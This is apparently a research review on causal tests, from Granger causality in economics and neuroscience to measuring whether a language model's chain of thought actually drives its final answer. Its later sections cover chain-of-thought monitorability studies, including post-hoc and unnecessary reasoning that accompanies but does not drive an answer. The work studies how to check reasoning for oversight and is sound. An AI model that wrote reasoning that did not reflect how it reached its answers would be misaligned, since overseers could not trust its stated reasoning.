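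The test can also find a cause that doesn't exist. For example, X might send a signal that reaches Y after one step and Z after two, while the researcher records only Y and Z. The signal appears in Y one step before it appears in Z, so Y Granger-causes Z, although silencing Y would leave Z unchanged. Recording X as well would remove the error, but most brain recordings leave out most of the cells. Fitting one model instead of two doesn't help, because X is still unrecorded.

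Slow sampling can erase a real influence. Yuan and Shou describe a system in which the test detects the influence when the researcher records every step, but not when the researcher records every second step. Two equations with suitable numbers are enough to produce this:

xₜ = 0.8xₜ₋₁ + noise

yₜ = 0.5xₜ₋₁ − 0.8yₜ₋₁ + noise

The coefficient 0.5 shows that x influences y, and a test on the complete data would find it. Over two steps, however, x reaches y by two routes. A rise of one unit in x leaves x higher by 0.8 at the next step, which raises y by 0.4 at the step after. The same rise also lifts y by 0.5 at the next step, which lowers y by 0.4 at the step after. The routes cancel, as the rudder's effects did in Hoover's example, leaving

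yₜ = 0.64yₜ₋₂ + noise.

Functional MRI is especially prone to this problem. It usually takes an image every second or so, but signals pass between brain regions in a small fraction of that time. The slow blood response it measures blurs their timing further.

Measurement noise can cause both false positives and false negatives in a Granger test. Suppose that x drives y, y has no effect on x, and the instrument measures x poorly. Because y responds to x, past values of y contain extra information about x. Combining them with the noisy readings of x gives a better estimate of x, and so a better prediction of its next reading. The test then wrongly detects an influence of y on x. The noisy readings of x may also be too inaccurate to help predict y, in which case the test misses the real influence of x on y.

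Yuan and Shou simulated two species to measure how much noise matters. The first species affected the second, but the second did not affect the first. They varied both process noise, such as random deaths, which changes the populations and so carries over into the future, and measurement noise, which affects only the readings. For each combination of noise levels, they ran 1,000 simulations and tested them with Barnett and Seth's software, which uses a single fit.

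Process noise and measurement noise each disrupted detection of the true influence at their strongest levels. At intermediate levels, the test often needed more process noise to work well when there was more measurement noise, though in a few conditions extra measurement noise improved the results. With no noise, the software correctly rejected the data as unsuitable. Yuan and Shou know of no method that reliably separates the two kinds of noise unless the system's equations are known, so a researcher usually can't tell which of these situations applies.

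One proposed safeguard is to reverse the recording in time and repeat the test. According to *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015), if the order of events really distinguishes the driver from the recipient, reversing time should weaken or reverse the apparent influence. The check is meant to catch false results caused by noise or by sensors that pick up a mixture of sources. It wouldn't expose the common cause described above, because in the reversed recording the signal arrives at Z before it arrives at Y, so the apparent influence reverses just as a real one would.

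### A chip with a known design

Nobody knows the full wiring and workings of a real brain, so researchers can't check these results against them. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied neuroscientists' methods to a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. This 1970s processor ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed all its connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate each of its 3,510 transistors while it started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*.

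They treated a transistor switching on as a nerve cell firing, and the games as three kinds of behaviour. Most of the methods found patterns much like those in real brains, but the patterns explained little about how the chip works.

| Method | What it found | What the design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | Only one physical type exists |
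| Relating each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong preferences | The five examples shown have no direct connection with brightness |
| Comparing transistors' activity | Weak correlations in pairs, strong coordination across many | Very simple interactions produce this pattern |
| Averaging activity over areas of the chip | Rhythms that differ between areas | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
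| Reducing all the activity to six components | Components that follow the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording ran the Granger analysis on the average activity in each of five areas of the chip. Two belonged to the decoder, which translates instructions into signals that control the rest of the chip. The other three held the status bits, the registers and the accumulator, which store small amounts of data during a calculation.

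The test correctly found that the decoder influences the status bits and that the registers influence the accumulator. For *Donkey Kong* it also wrongly found communication between the two parts of the decoder, which work independently. For *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. The paper doesn't trace these errors to particular causes, but several problems on Yuan and Shou's list could explain them. The chip is deterministic, the five areas leave out much of the circuit, and each signal is an average over many transistors.

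Jonas and Kording also intervened on every part of the system, which economists and most neuroscientists can't do. They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of 1,565 others stopped none. Another 200 were each necessary for two games, and 186 for just one.

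*Donkey Kong* does need some of those 186 transistors to start, and neither a common cause nor measurement noise can explain that finding away. But it would be a mistake to call them "*Donkey Kong* transistors". They carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and a game depends on a particular transistor if its program happens to need that operation while starting up, so a different game might need it too.

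The transistors that made no difference are no easier to interpret. The test ended at the first frame, so damage that would have spoiled the game a minute later counted as harmless. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor by forcing it to stay on, and holding it off might have produced a different list. Damage to a brain is even harder to interpret because other regions can take over the work of a damaged one.

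Jonas and Kording caution that brains differ from processors in many ways, including randomness and far greater parallelism. To improve the experiments, they suggest changing the task more than the damage. If the chip could have repeated one mathematical operation at every step, a failure after disabling a transistor would have pointed to that operation. Starting a video game involves so many operations at once that a failure could have come from any of them.

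## A Granger test applied to a chain of thought

Granger's test needs a record of events in order, and a chain of thought is such a record. The steps take the place of the money supply, and the model's final answer takes the place of national income. The test asks whether a step helps to predict the answer for someone who already has the prefix, meaning the question plus all the reasoning written so far. Step S Granger-causes answer A if

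P(A | prefix, S) ≠ P(A | prefix).

The usual measure of the improvement is conditional mutual information:

I(A; S | prefix) = H(A | prefix) − H(A | prefix, S).

H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no answer has an entropy of 1 bit when both answers are equally likely, about 0.47 bits when one has a probability of 0.9, and zero when one is certain. The formula therefore measures how much reading one more step reduces uncertainty about the answer, on average. If both answers are equally likely before the step, and the step always leaves one of them with a probability of 0.9, it removes about 0.53 bits of uncertainty.

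The scores of successive steps add up to the score of the whole chain, and each step's score measures only the information it adds to the text before it. If a model writes a running total of 604 and always repeats it in the next line, the repetition scores zero, even if the model later reads the total from the repeated line.

*Think or Not?* (2025) comes close to this test. After each step, it adds a prompt for the final answer and computes the entropy from the model's own probabilities for each option. The change in entropy gives a value for a single step in a single chain, but that value can mislead. Suppose a step lowers the probability of yes from 0.9 to 0.1 on a yes-or-no question. The model now favors no, but the entropy is 0.47 bits before and after, so the step scores zero. The change in the probability of the correct option, which *Think or Not?* also tracks, would show the reversal.

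Two other papers measure how well the steps predict the *correct* answer: *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) and *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (Ton, Taufiq and Liu, 2024). No step can cause the correct answer, because 204 + 443 is 647 whatever the model writes. These scores can help to find faulty steps, but a test of influence has to use the answer the model actually gives.

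### A false positive from mixing questions

Suppose a model always answers yes to question 1 and no to question 2, whatever it writes on the way. Its steps lean towards the answer it is going to give 90% of the time. With 100 runs of each question, the results are:

| | Step leans yes | Step leans no |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 90 runs, all answer yes | 10 runs, all answer yes |
| Question 2 | 10 runs, all answer no | 90 runs, all answer no |
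| Both together | 100 runs, 90 answer yes | 100 runs, 10 answer yes |

In the pooled data, the final answer is yes with probability 0.9 after a yes-leaning step and 0.1 after a no-leaning step, so the step provides 0.53 bits of information about the answer. But within each question, the probability of yes is the same after either kind of step. The question is a common cause of the step and the answer, just as air pressure affects both the barometer reading and the storm.

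Ton and colleagues deliberately created a similar misleading correlation. They had GPT-4 solve grade-school math problems, getting every multiplication wrong and every other operation right. They then selected solutions so that all those with wrong final answers used both multiplication and subtraction, and those with right answers used neither. A program trained to predict whether the final answer would be right put the average probability of a right answer at 0.013 for subtraction steps and 0.024 for multiplication steps. The subtractions were correct but appeared in the same solutions as the faulty multiplications. Ton and colleagues avoided penalizing correct steps this way by measuring how much each step improved the prediction of the correct answer compared with the preceding text alone. Subtraction then scored 1.06 and multiplication 0.026.

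*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also identifies the question as a confounding factor, and looks for correlations within groups of similar questions, such as those with similar entropy. Grouping removes a false positive only if it separates the questions that produce it. In the table above, the model is certain of its answer to both questions, so they would fall into the same entropy group and the false positive would remain.

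Leamer complained that nobody in economics knows which controls to include. For a language model, the list of controls is short and complete because the prefix contains everything that came before the step. An experimenter can also run the model on the same prefix as often as needed, while economists can't repeat the historical periods they study.

### A false negative from a step that never varies

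At temperature 0, a model that writes "204 + 400 = 604" once will write it every time it gets the same prefix. The step adds no information beyond the prefix, so its Granger score is zero. Overwriting the 604 with 704 might still change the answer to 747.

*Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) proves a general version of this limit. Given the text before a step, the step's mutual information with the answer can't exceed the step's entropy. The paper uses step entropy to decide which parts of a chain to cut. But the proof shows only that a predictable step adds little information about the answer. The step may be predictable because the calculation requires it, in which case removing it could change the answer.

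The same problem affects steps that rarely vary. Suppose the model writes 604 in 99.9% of runs and 704 in the rest, and its answer always follows the number. The step completely controls the answer but scores only about 0.01 bits. If the two numbers were equally common, it would score 1 bit. The score therefore combines the size of the effect with how often the step varies.

The Granger test failed to detect the effect of Buiter's central bank for the same reason, since the bank always responded to the last output gap in the same way. No one can ask a central bank to set interest rates partly at random, but an experimenter can add randomness to a model's reasoning steps by raising its temperature.

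The answer has to vary as well. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) illustrates this with two kinds of reasoning and two kinds of computer code that might follow. The mutual information is 1 bit if both kinds of code are equally common and the reasoning determines which one appears, but zero if the model always writes the same kind. A crude labelling scheme can also produce a zero by giving every chain the same label, even though differences in the full text might still predict the answer.

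### Sampling as a randomised experiment

Unrecorded common causes make Granger tests unreliable in economics and neuroscience, but a language model allows a way around them. Chatzi, Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, describe the writing of each token with two equations:

Dᵢ = f(prefixᵢ)

Tᵢ = g(Dᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here D is the set of probabilities the network computes, and U is the random noise the sampling program uses to choose token T. The same prefix always gives the same D, and the noise is independent from one token to the next. The model stores activations from earlier positions, but the text determines these too, so the model has no memory apart from the text.

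Now suppose that an experimenter fixes a prefix and lets the model continue from it many times.

1. The prefix and its activations are the same in every run, so only the noise drawn during the step determines which step the model writes.
2. The answer depends on the prefix, the step and the noise drawn afterwards.
3. The later noise is independent of the noise that selected the step.

Runs that contain step s therefore differ systematically from runs that contain step s′ only in the text of that step and its consequences. In symbols,

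P(A | prefix, S = s) = P(A | prefix, do(S = s)).

Here, observing the step is as good as setting it. If 600 runs contain s and 540 of them end in yes, while 400 contain s′ and 120 of them end in yes, then writing s instead of s′ raises the chance of yes from 30% to 90%, give or take sampling error. The model's activations before the step may already make yes more likely, but they do so equally in every run, so they can't explain the difference. The noise is Leamer's surrogate exogenous variable. It is a better one than the weatherman's health because the experimenter knows how the program generates it.

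The equation describes averages over runs, so it doesn't determine what would have happened in one particular run if a step had been different. Chatzi and colleagues point out that two sampling programs can have identical probabilities but produce different outputs when the text is changed and the random noise is kept the same. They choose a program with a stability property. If it drew "A" when A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.4, it will draw A again from the same noise when an edit raises A to 0.7. They can then replay a run with one word changed, but the result depends partly on their choice of program.

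The argument also works for a whole chain, with the question as the prefix. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) samples 16 chains for one prompt, then compares an answer's probability after its own chain with its average probability after all 16. If these are 0.9 and 0.45, the chain has doubled the answer's probability, which counts as 1 bit.

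Anwar and colleagues note that mutual information can be positive even when the chain is a post-hoc explanation or contains part of the answer. This is consistent with the claim that such differences are causal. Suppose a model begins with "The answer is yes" in half its runs and "The answer is no" in the others, and then defends whichever it wrote. The defence is post-hoc, but the opening sentence decided the answer, because the prompt had left it open. The test correctly detects the text's influence on the answer, although that influence did not come from reasoning.

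Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, argues that next-token prediction is a form of Granger causal inference. The prompt meets Granger's definition of a cause if it changes the probabilities of the next token. Bai adds Judea Pearl's objection that Granger causality captures only association, and concludes that models of this kind can't reach genuine causal reasoning. The objection fails for a prompt's influence on a model's output, as the similar one in *CausalFlip* did, because whoever writes the prompt sets it from outside the model. This doesn't settle whether the objection holds for what models can learn about the world.

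### Where the argument stops

To isolate the effect of a single step, the test must hold fixed the earlier reasoning as well as the question, because either can influence both the step and the final answer. For example, a model might misread the question in its first sentence, abandon several attempts at a solution and then answer wrongly. The abandoned attempts would predict the error even if the misreading had caused both.

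This affects *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, in which Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 chains per question from each of ten reasoning models and subtracted each question's average before looking for correlations. In all ten models, chains with a smaller share of steps in abandoned branches were more often correct. Subtracting the average removes differences between questions, but not differences in earlier text between chains for the same question. For most of the models, the 16 chains also came from four temperature settings, and temperature could affect both the number of abandoned attempts and the accuracy.

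Feng and colleagues then tried two tests of causation. In one, they sampled 64 answers per problem and picked the one whose chain had the smallest share of abandoned steps. This raised accuracy on the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition by roughly 5 to 13%. They call this causal evidence, but the method would work even if the share of abandoned steps only predicted accuracy and didn't affect it. Similarly, someone who goes walking only when the barometer is high will have drier walks, even though the barometer doesn't affect the weather.

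In the other test, which does intervene, Feng and colleagues took chains that had led to wrong answers, deleted an abandoned branch and let the model continue. For comparison, they also let it continue from the same point with the branch left in. Deleting the last abandoned branch raised accuracy from 9.7% to 23.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 16.5% to 27.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. A second chance can't explain the gain, because the model got one either way. Replacing the branch with a short summary kept most of the gain. This is good evidence that a long failed attempt makes later success less likely, at least in chains that have already gone wrong.

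The randomisation argument also fails when the visible text is only a summary of the reasoning, as it is for some commercial models. The hidden reasoning produces both the summary and the answer, so a sentence in the summary can predict the answer without affecting it, even when the question stays the same.

The Granger test also fails inside the network. Mechanistic Validity's *C07 — Granger Causality* describes a version that uses layers in place of time and checks whether activity in an earlier layer helps predict activity in a later one. It warns that shared inputs can make the results misleading. Nothing is sampled at random between layers, so a given text fixes the activity in all of them. The test therefore has to compare different texts, which brings back the problem of mixed questions.

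Even a sound comparison doesn't show whether the step's content, wording or length mattered. Sampling also covers only on-policy text, which the model would plausibly write at that point. An off-policy step, inserted by someone else, may have quite a different effect. Just as Leamer's plant responded differently to a wet summer and to permanent irrigation, a model might follow its own occasional slips but reject an error that someone else inserted.

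### Studies that infer a causal structure

Bao and colleagues based their causal structures on interventions, but in 2024 they also compared whether the reasoning was correct with whether the answer was correct. When GPT-3.5-Turbo added numbers, more than 60% of its incorrect chains still ended in the right sum, as did 74% of GPT-4's. They found no such mismatches for either model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

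When a chain is wrong but the answer is right, the stated steps alone could not have produced that answer. A chain and answer that are both right or both wrong give much weaker evidence about whether the steps caused the answer. Bao and colleagues used temperature 0, so their correct and incorrect chains came mostly from different questions. Easy questions may lead to good chains and good answers, and hard questions to bad chains and bad answers, even if the chain and the answer don't influence each other.

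The September 2025 study by Fu and colleagues compares accuracy before and after an intervention, again mostly at temperature 0. In the ideal causal chain, randomising the reasoning affects the answer and a wrong suggestion in the prompt doesn't. This pattern appeared in 30% of model-task pairs for ordinary models and 63% for reasoning models.

Those percentages depend heavily on the significance threshold for drawing an arrow. Randomising GPT-4's reasoning on 204 logic problems lowered its accuracy by 4.9 points, which did not count as an influence. A wrong suggestion lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on 500 additions by only 1.8 points, which did. GPT-4 on GSM8K was classified as an ideal causal chain in the 2024 paper, but in 2025 neither the reasoning nor the suggestion had a significant effect. Because the classification changed this much between two similar experiments, it is a poor basis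 for claims about how a model reasons.

The threshold also complicates a finding about training. Fu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with rewards for correct final answers, and the number of tasks with the ideal structure rose from one to four out of six. But the average effect of randomising the reasoning fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7% of the largest possible effect. More tasks had the ideal structure because wrong suggestions no longer had a significant effect on three of them. The training made the model harder to mislead, but there is no sign that its answers came to depend more on its reasoning.

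Other researchers turn the text into a graph in which steps are points connected by arrows. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) looks for each step's sources only among earlier steps, so every arrow points forward. An arrow means that the later step depends on the earlier one in meaning. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses only the shape of such a graph to predict the quality of the reasoning, which does not show that the shape causes the quality.

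In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) graphed how steps follow from one another in 1,260 chains of thought from five models. In reasoning models, most erroneous steps did not feed into the final answer. But the causal dependencies they found between steps inside the models did not match the graphs. A reader's account of which step follows from which is therefore an unreliable guide to which steps the model uses.

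Structure learning in the strict sense searches for the set of arrows that best explains how a large group of variables change together. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) applied it to features of the activations in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*. They checked the resulting graph by intervening on features. Interventions chosen with the graph scored 5.65 for their effects on other features, compared with 1.03 for random ones. The graph evidently finds influential features, but these scores are averages, so they don't confirm each arrow.

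### Questions to ask of an experiment

Of the four failures Yuan and Shou describe, measurement noise matters least here because a log can record every token exactly. The table below gives counterparts of the other three, with step size in place of sampling rate.

In experiments that damage the text, the model can also compensate by repairing a damaged step or using other steps in its place. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) recommends first checking whether the model can answer from the question alone. Models often could on an easy set of arithmetic comparisons, so their success with damaged chains didn't show whether they relied on the chains. On a set of GSM8K problems, accuracy was 97% with the chain and 6% without it, so damaging the chain is a more meaningful test there.

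| Issue | Question to ask | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Do the runs share the same prefix, and is the full reasoning visible? | Different questions, earlier text or hidden reasoning can produce both the step and the answer. |
| Variation | Does the step vary, and can the answer change? | A constant step scores zero even if the answer depends on it. |
| Compensation | Can the model repair the step, find the same information elsewhere or answer without the chain? | The answer may survive the loss of a step that the model normally uses. |
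| Invariance | Does the effect persist with other prompts, temperatures and kinds of edit? | A model may treat its own text differently from inserted text. |
| Size of step | Is the unit a token, a sentence or the whole chain? | An early sentence can take the credit for later ones, and a repeated result can hide the effect of either copy. |
| What changed | Did the edit alter the meaning, the wording, the length or several of these? | The effect may come from a property that the experimenter didn't mean to change. |

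## Cutting the reasoning short

If a model needs all of its reasoning to reach an answer, removing the end of the reasoning should change the answer. A test called early answering checks this as follows:

1. The model reasons about a question and answers it.
2. The experimenter splits the chain of thought into steps, usually sentences.
3. The experimenter keeps only the question and the first few steps, then adds words that call for an answer, such as "The single, most likely answer is".
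4. The model answers at once, without writing any more reasoning.
5. The experimenter repeats this for every possible cut, from no steps to all of them, and compares each answer with the original one.

For the sum 204 + 443, the cuts would come before the first line and after each of the three lines, which give 604, 644 and 647. A model that answers 647 at the first cut didn't need the lines, but it may still have used them when they were present, much as GPT-OSS-20B often copied the sums that Kang and colleagues had altered. Early answering measures whether the text is necessary, so it can miss text that the model uses but doesn't need.

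### Scores on eight tasks

Lanham and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The reasoning chains averaged only four sentences.

The researchers compared the tasks by plotting how often the model gave its original answer against the share of the chain it had seen, then measuring the area above the curve. Suppose that on three-step problems the model gives its original answer 40% of the time with no steps, 50% after one, 80% after two and 100% after three. If these points are joined with straight lines, the area above the lines is 0.33. A model that gave its original answer every time, even with no steps, would score zero.

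| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% | 4.4 |
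| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% | 2.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% | 0.8 |

Lanham and colleagues found little correlation between the score and the gain in accuracy. The correlation is about 0.7 across all eight tasks, but about −0.1 without AQuA, which has both the highest score and the largest gain.

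Reasoning can influence many answers without improving accuracy much, because accuracy reflects only the net change. If reasoning corrects 20 answers in every 100 and makes 19 correct ones wrong, it has changed 39 answers but raised accuracy by only one percentage point. Something like this probably happened on LogiQA. On HellaSwag, the reasoning lowered accuracy overall, but it still had a causal influence on the answers.

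A score near zero is harder to interpret. The model got 96% of ARC Easy right without reasoning, so there was very little for the reasoning to change.

The score also depends on how capable the model is. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues found the same pattern on sums of 2 to 16 numbers, where reasoning changed the answer less often for larger models and easier sums. The most likely explanation is that larger models can solve more of these problems without written reasoning.

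The effect also depends on how the model structures its reasoning. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had one model split each question into smaller ones, answer those separately without seeing the original question, and then combine the results. Compared with ordinary reasoning, this raised a similar area score from 10.8 to 20.5 out of 100 but lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 81.8%.

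They take the higher score as a sign that the model relies more on this kind of reasoning. The score may also depend on where the information appears in the reasoning. To decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model looked up the two dates separately, and the first date alone can't settle the question. An ordinary chain of reasoning could state the answer in its first sentence.

### The commitment boundary

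*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) applied early answering to the much longer chains of three reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B A4B. The questions came from MATH-500 (competition mathematics), AIME 2025 (harder competition problems), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science).

After each sentence i, they ended the model's reasoning, asked for the final answer and recorded the model's confidence, pᵢ. The contribution of a sentence is the change

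Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest Δᵢ. The paper's main text defines confidence as the probability of whichever answer the model favours at that point, while an appendix uses the probability of the first token of the eventual answer. The appendix's definition suits the purpose better, because under the main text's definition a jump towards a confident wrong guess could count as the moment of commitment.

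In 3,119 chains that GPT-OSS-20B wrote for MATH-500, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The position of the boundary depended mostly on the model. It often came after 13–23% of the tokens for Gemma and after 43–68% for GPT-OSS-20B. On MATH-500, a detector that stopped Qwen3-14B's reasoning too early in only 2% of chains saved a median of 48% of the tokens, which implies that the boundary typically came no later than about halfway through.

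After the boundary, confidence stayed at or above the midpoint between its value with no reasoning and its value with full reasoning. Scalena and colleagues call the remaining steps *epiphenomenal*, meaning they accompany the answer without affecting it.

Before the boundary, the models often favoured other answers and then dropped them. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS-20B's chains averaged 688 tokens when they contained such a guess and 306 when they didn't. Two chains for the same question tended to contain the same guesses, with a median overlap of 71%. The question evidently strongly influences which guesses a model makes and later drops.

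### What the jump measures

This score is incremental, like Granger's, but a common cause can't produce a false result here. Both runs use the same question and earlier text, and the experimenter decides whether to include the next sentence, so any difference in the forced answer is an effect of that sentence.

The forced answer can differ from the answer the model would have given if it had continued. Suppose a model that has to stop after "604 + 40 = 644" answers 647 with probability 0.6, and that one more line raises this to 0.99. Cutting the reasoning short therefore attributes an effect of 0.39 to that line. But if the model were free to continue from 644, it might write the line itself and answer 647 in 99 runs out of 100, so having the line already written would barely change the eventual answer. An early sentence that chooses a method could determine the eventual answer while barely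 changing the forced one.

A jump may also mark where the model first writes down its answer. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave open reasoning models only the beginning of their chains on MATH-500 and AIME problems. Accuracy depended on how often that beginning already stated the answer. If the jump comes at the sentence containing 647, it shows that the model can copy a number, but the work that produced the number may lie in earlier sentences.

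Checking creates another difficulty, because a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose the model is confident of a wrong answer in 5 chains out of 100, and rechecking corrects 4 of them. In those 4, the jump to the final answer comes at the correction, so the boundary will usually move there and the check will count as useful reasoning. In the other 96, the check changes nothing and counts as epiphenomenal. The definition therefore classifies checks by whether they change the answer, which is why checks after the boundary rarely change it.

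The wording of a step doesn't help tell the two apart. Scalena and colleagues found that "wait" and "but" were among the most frequent signs of reconsideration both before and after the boundary. To learn whether a check works, an experimenter has to insert an error for it to find, as the error-insertion studies do.

Every chain has a largest jump, even one in which confidence climbs smoothly. If the largest jump were placed at random, it would come halfway through on average, so GPT-OSS-20B's boundaries near the middle mean little by themselves. Gemma's early boundaries are more informative.

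The ratio of 4.6 is better evidence of an abrupt change, but it doesn't have to mean that one sentence caused it. Suppose the odds of the final answer start at 1 to 500 and each of three sentences multiplies them by 50. The odds become 1 to 10, then 5 to 1, then 250 to 1. The probability rises from 0.2% to 9%, then 83%, then 99.6%, so the middle sentence's jump is 4.6 times the next largest, although all three sentences changed the odds by the same factor. The measured ratio rules out a slow, even rise over dozens of sentences, but a few equally important sentences could produce the same ratio.

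Scalena and colleagues left out chains where the model was already right without reasoning, and those where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Their results therefore describe problems on which reasoning helped a great deal, and don't measure how often it helps. On easier problems, an even larger share of the text may be unnecessary. The researchers also discarded chains in which a different guess began with the same token as the final answer, which affected 57% of Gemma's chains on AIME 2025.

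### Altering the numbers before and after

Scalena and colleagues also tested the boundary by changing numbers in the reasoning. They randomly picked a share of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's chains for AIME 2025 and raised or lowered each by 1 to 5. The model saw either only the text up to the boundary, with altered numbers, or the whole chain, with numbers altered only after the boundary. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer.

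| Share of numbers altered | Text up to the boundary only, altered | Whole chain, altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The gap is large, but the two conditions also differ in how much intact text they leave. When the alterations come after the boundary, the model can still read all the reasoning before it, which was enough to produce the answer. When they come before it, the rest of the chain is missing, so the model has no intact reasoning to read. A fairer comparison would alter the early numbers and leave the later text in place. The answer might then stay the same because the later text repeats the important results, and by the same logic the early reasoning would look epiphenomenal.

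The 72% is also hard to reconcile with the later steps having no influence. Deleting everything after the boundary changed none of the answers in the retained chains, but altering half the numbers in that text changed 28%. These steps are better described as "unnecessary" than "epiphenomenal", because the model did not need them but used them when they were present, perhaps by copying a damaged result from near the end.

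Scalena and colleagues prefer cutting text to altering it because the effects of an alteration depend on how the model interprets the edited passage. The model may detect an error and rely less on what follows, or it may ignore the text and work out the answer without writing the steps. A shortened chain has the advantage of containing only the model's own words, which avoids the unnatural effects of off-policy text. However, they acknowledge that requiring an immediate answer is itself an intervention. Cutting also doesn't prevent the model from calculating without writing the steps. If the chain stops at 644, the model may add the last 3 this way, and the missing line will appear to have had no effect on the answer.

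They add that steps after the boundary could still matter in ways that forcing an answer can't test, such as by adjusting the model's confidence or helping with a follow-up question. Stopping early also lowers accuracy. When a detector trained on the model's activations ended GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on MATH-500, the model kept 89% of its full accuracy and used 39% fewer tokens. A more cautious setting kept 98% and used 26% fewer. Some of that loss comes from the detector stopping before the boundary, so it doesn't measure the value of the later text alone.

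### What a model cannot do without writing

A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may give the same answer even if its written reasoning is changed or cut short. But if no model of this kind can solve a problem without writing, the answer has to depend on something the model wrote. Complexity theory, the study of the resources that problems require, provides an argument that such problems exist.

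Each pass through a model has a fixed number of layers, however long the question is. As Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) summarise in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, this means that a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ if it answers immediately. Circuits can solve these problems in a fixed number of stages, with a number of components that grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

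Writing out reasoning steps extends the range of problems a transformer can solve, and how far depends on how much it writes. If the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, writing adds little. If it grows in proportion to the length, a slightly modified transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time and updates its state after each. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), writing T tokens raises the limit on consecutive calculations from the network's depth to T.

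He and colleagues apply this to models that already exist. They define a task's *ceiling* as the best accuracy any TC⁰ circuit can reach on it. If an experimenter replaces the chain with something that doesn't depend on its content, the model and the replacement together still form such a circuit, so accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. This holds for every transformer, regardless of its training.

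Their main example is a list of rearrangements of five objects, each drawn from a set of 60. The task is to find the overall result of carrying them out in order, and a guess is right one time in 60. A model with a chain can write down the running result after each rearrangement. Small transformers trained this way solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128, but did no better than guessing when He and colleagues erased their chains. Transformers trained without chains also failed once the lists were too long for their depth, which suggests that the first models didn't fail only because they had never learned to answer directly.

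Among other things, the argument assumes that the model's numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the text's length. According to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), rounding every operation to a constant precision limits transformers to an even weaker class, AC⁰.

It also assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class that contains the rearrangement task. Most researchers believe this, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also settle the corresponding question for circuits with just two stages, which *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) describes as a major open problem. Wide belief is less reassuring than it used to be. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another conjecture that much of the field relied on,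 though that refutation doesn't show that TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal.

Finally, the limits apply to sufficiently long inputs, and a particular problem may be short enough for one pass. A theorem from 2024 by Chen, Peng and Wu avoids the unproved conjecture but makes this last difficulty plain. For a model with L layers, H attention heads of dimension d, and p bits per number, it guarantees failure on a certain chain of L dependent lookups when

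H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where n is the length of the prompt. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, solved this for n. For Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the guarantee begins at a prompt length with more than 10³⁴ digits.

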